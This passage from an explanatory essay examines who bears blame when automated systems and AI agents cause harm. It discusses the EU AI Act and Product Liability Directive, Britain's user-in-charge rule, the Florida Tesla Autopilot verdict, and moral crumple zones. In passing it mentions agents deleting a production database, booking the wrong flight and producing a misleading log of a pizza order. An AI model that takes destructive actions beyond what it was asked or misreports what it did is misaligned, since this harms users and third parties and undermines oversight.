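| A job-seeker improves their own CV | No | Nobody |
| A traveller books a flight | No | Nobody |

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, so the passage on general-purpose systems may change.

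### When do the high-risk rules apply?

None of the Act's high-risk requirements for design and oversight apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

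The main reasons were that national authorities and technical standards weren't ready. The standards matter because a company that follows them can presume it complies with the law. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly. For agents, which companies update constantly, this exemption may not last long. But a provider might argue that each update was minor.

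### The user-in-charge in Britain

Cars fall largely outside the AI Act's oversight articles because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval, including UN Regulation 157. Britain has gone further and rewritten the legal position of the person in the driver's seat. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of the idea, the Law Commission's 2018 proposal that a self-driving car should have a "user in charge", who is not a driver but can take over if required.

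The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted this role. While an authorised self-driving feature is in control, the user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the regulator deals with the company responsible for the feature, known as the authorised self-driving entity. The user still has duties such as insuring the car and keeping it roadworthy.

The immunity depends on the user responding to a transition demand (a takeover request). Once the time allowed for the handover runs out, the user is legally a driver again, even if they haven't touched the wheel. Under the Act, the car should therefore allow enough time for the handover and cope safely if nobody takes over.

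The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart concluded that a car shouldn't count as self-driving if its safety depends on the user reacting to anything other than a transition demand. This requires less of the user than SAE International does, which also expects them to react to a burst tyre, and it fits the evidence from driving experiments better. But the immunity still ends at the same moment for everyone, including an older driver who has been reading and needs longer than most to take over.

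The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it takes effect only when ministers bring it into force. In 2025, the government planned to allow pilot schemes for self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026 and to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no British motorist has the immunity yet, and someone using a hands-free system today is still legally the driver.

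No comparable law protects the users of AI agents. The British model would be hard to copy directly, because it relies on a public authority that checks each self-driving feature before anyone receives immunity for using it.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

Regulators investigate crashes, which can lead to a recall, but they don't decide how much of the blame belongs to the driver. A federal jury in Miami had to decide that in August 2025.

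In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he admitted he wasn't watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

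The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the compensation for the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial.

The jurors evidently thought that a manufacturer could deserve severe punishment for relying on a driver even if the driver was mostly at fault. In February 2026, the judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal.

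A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. The Florida case is also an imperfect test of Level 2 supervision, because McGee was pressing the accelerator as well as not watching the road.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

An injured person in Florida had to persuade a jury to punish a company. In the EU, someone harmed by a defective product has to show only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. A new Product Liability Directive explicitly extends this rule to software, including AI systems and cloud software. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law.

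Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it and the needs of the group it is intended for. The directive's introduction adds that a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. If a company knows that users approve almost every prompt from its agent, a court might not accept that a prompt made a dangerous design safe.

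The directive also makes a case easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Without these rules, a user whose only evidence is an illegible log would have little chance of winning.

However, the directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If an agent deletes someone's family photos, they may have a claim. PocketOS would have no claim for its production database. A traveller whose agent booked the wrong flight would have no claim for the fare either, because that loss is purely financial. The directive also excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity,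 which could rule out claims over agents such as OpenClaw.

Courts can reduce compensation if the victim was partly at fault. They will therefore have to decide whether approving a dangerous command without reading it counts as fault, and nobody yet knows how they will rule.

### What agent providers' terms say

Where no such law applies, the contract between the provider and the user matters more. Under Anthropic's consumer terms in late 2025, users were responsible for the actions the service took for them and were not to rely on those actions without checking them. Under OpenAI's general terms at that time, users were responsible for their content, including the model's output, and were to evaluate it, with human review where appropriate.

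Both companies also limited what they would pay, however much damage the agent did. OpenAI's standard cap was the amount the customer had paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever was greater. Anthropic's was similar but counted only six months. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap was $240 at OpenAI and $120 at Anthropic.

Consumer law can override such limits, and manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude liability under the new directive. But the directive doesn't cover some losses, such as money spent on the wrong flight, and the terms may leave users to bear most of these. The airline can usually hold users to the booking too. In nearly every American state, a contract formed by software can be valid even if no person reviewed the terms.

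### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human can take the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

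One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light had misled the operators, though early accounts stressed their mistakes. The light showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, not that the valve had closed. Magentic-UI's log of the pizza order misled its user in much the same way.

The Tempe crash fits her argument. Uber's decisions had left the operator as the only safeguard, but prosecutors in 2019 found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They later charged the operator, who bore some of the blame, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

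In an experiment, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more. The Florida jury also gave the driver the larger share of the blame, but its verdict shows that the person at the controls doesn't always bear all of it.

Approval prompts could make the problem worse for agent users, because each click leaves a record that the user agreed. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that such a record is weak evidence of an informed decision, but it might still be treated as consent in a dispute.

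### Should people who delegate bear some of the blame?

Users, though, choose the task, decide what the agent can access, and benefit when it works. If they never had to answer for the results, they would have less reason to keep backups or to refuse an agent access it doesn't need. The agent can also harm other people, like the stranger who lost a place on a gym's waiting list. That person had no say, and it seems unfair for the user who sent the agent to owe them nothing.

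The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When an AI agent causes the accident, that is sometimes the user. A traveller can check in a few seconds whether a flight arrives in time for a wedding, while the provider can't check it at all. But the provider can block commands that erase a live database, which protects all its customers at once, including those who wouldn't understand such a command if they read it.

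Greater liability probably wouldn't make people much better at reviewing prompts. Many already risk their own files and money, and complacency isn't a choice they make each time. Users have much more control over what they hand over to an agent. Someone who connects an agent to a shared database with no backup can take as long as they like over that decision, and it seems fairer to hold them responsible for it than for the fiftieth prompt they approved that afternoon.
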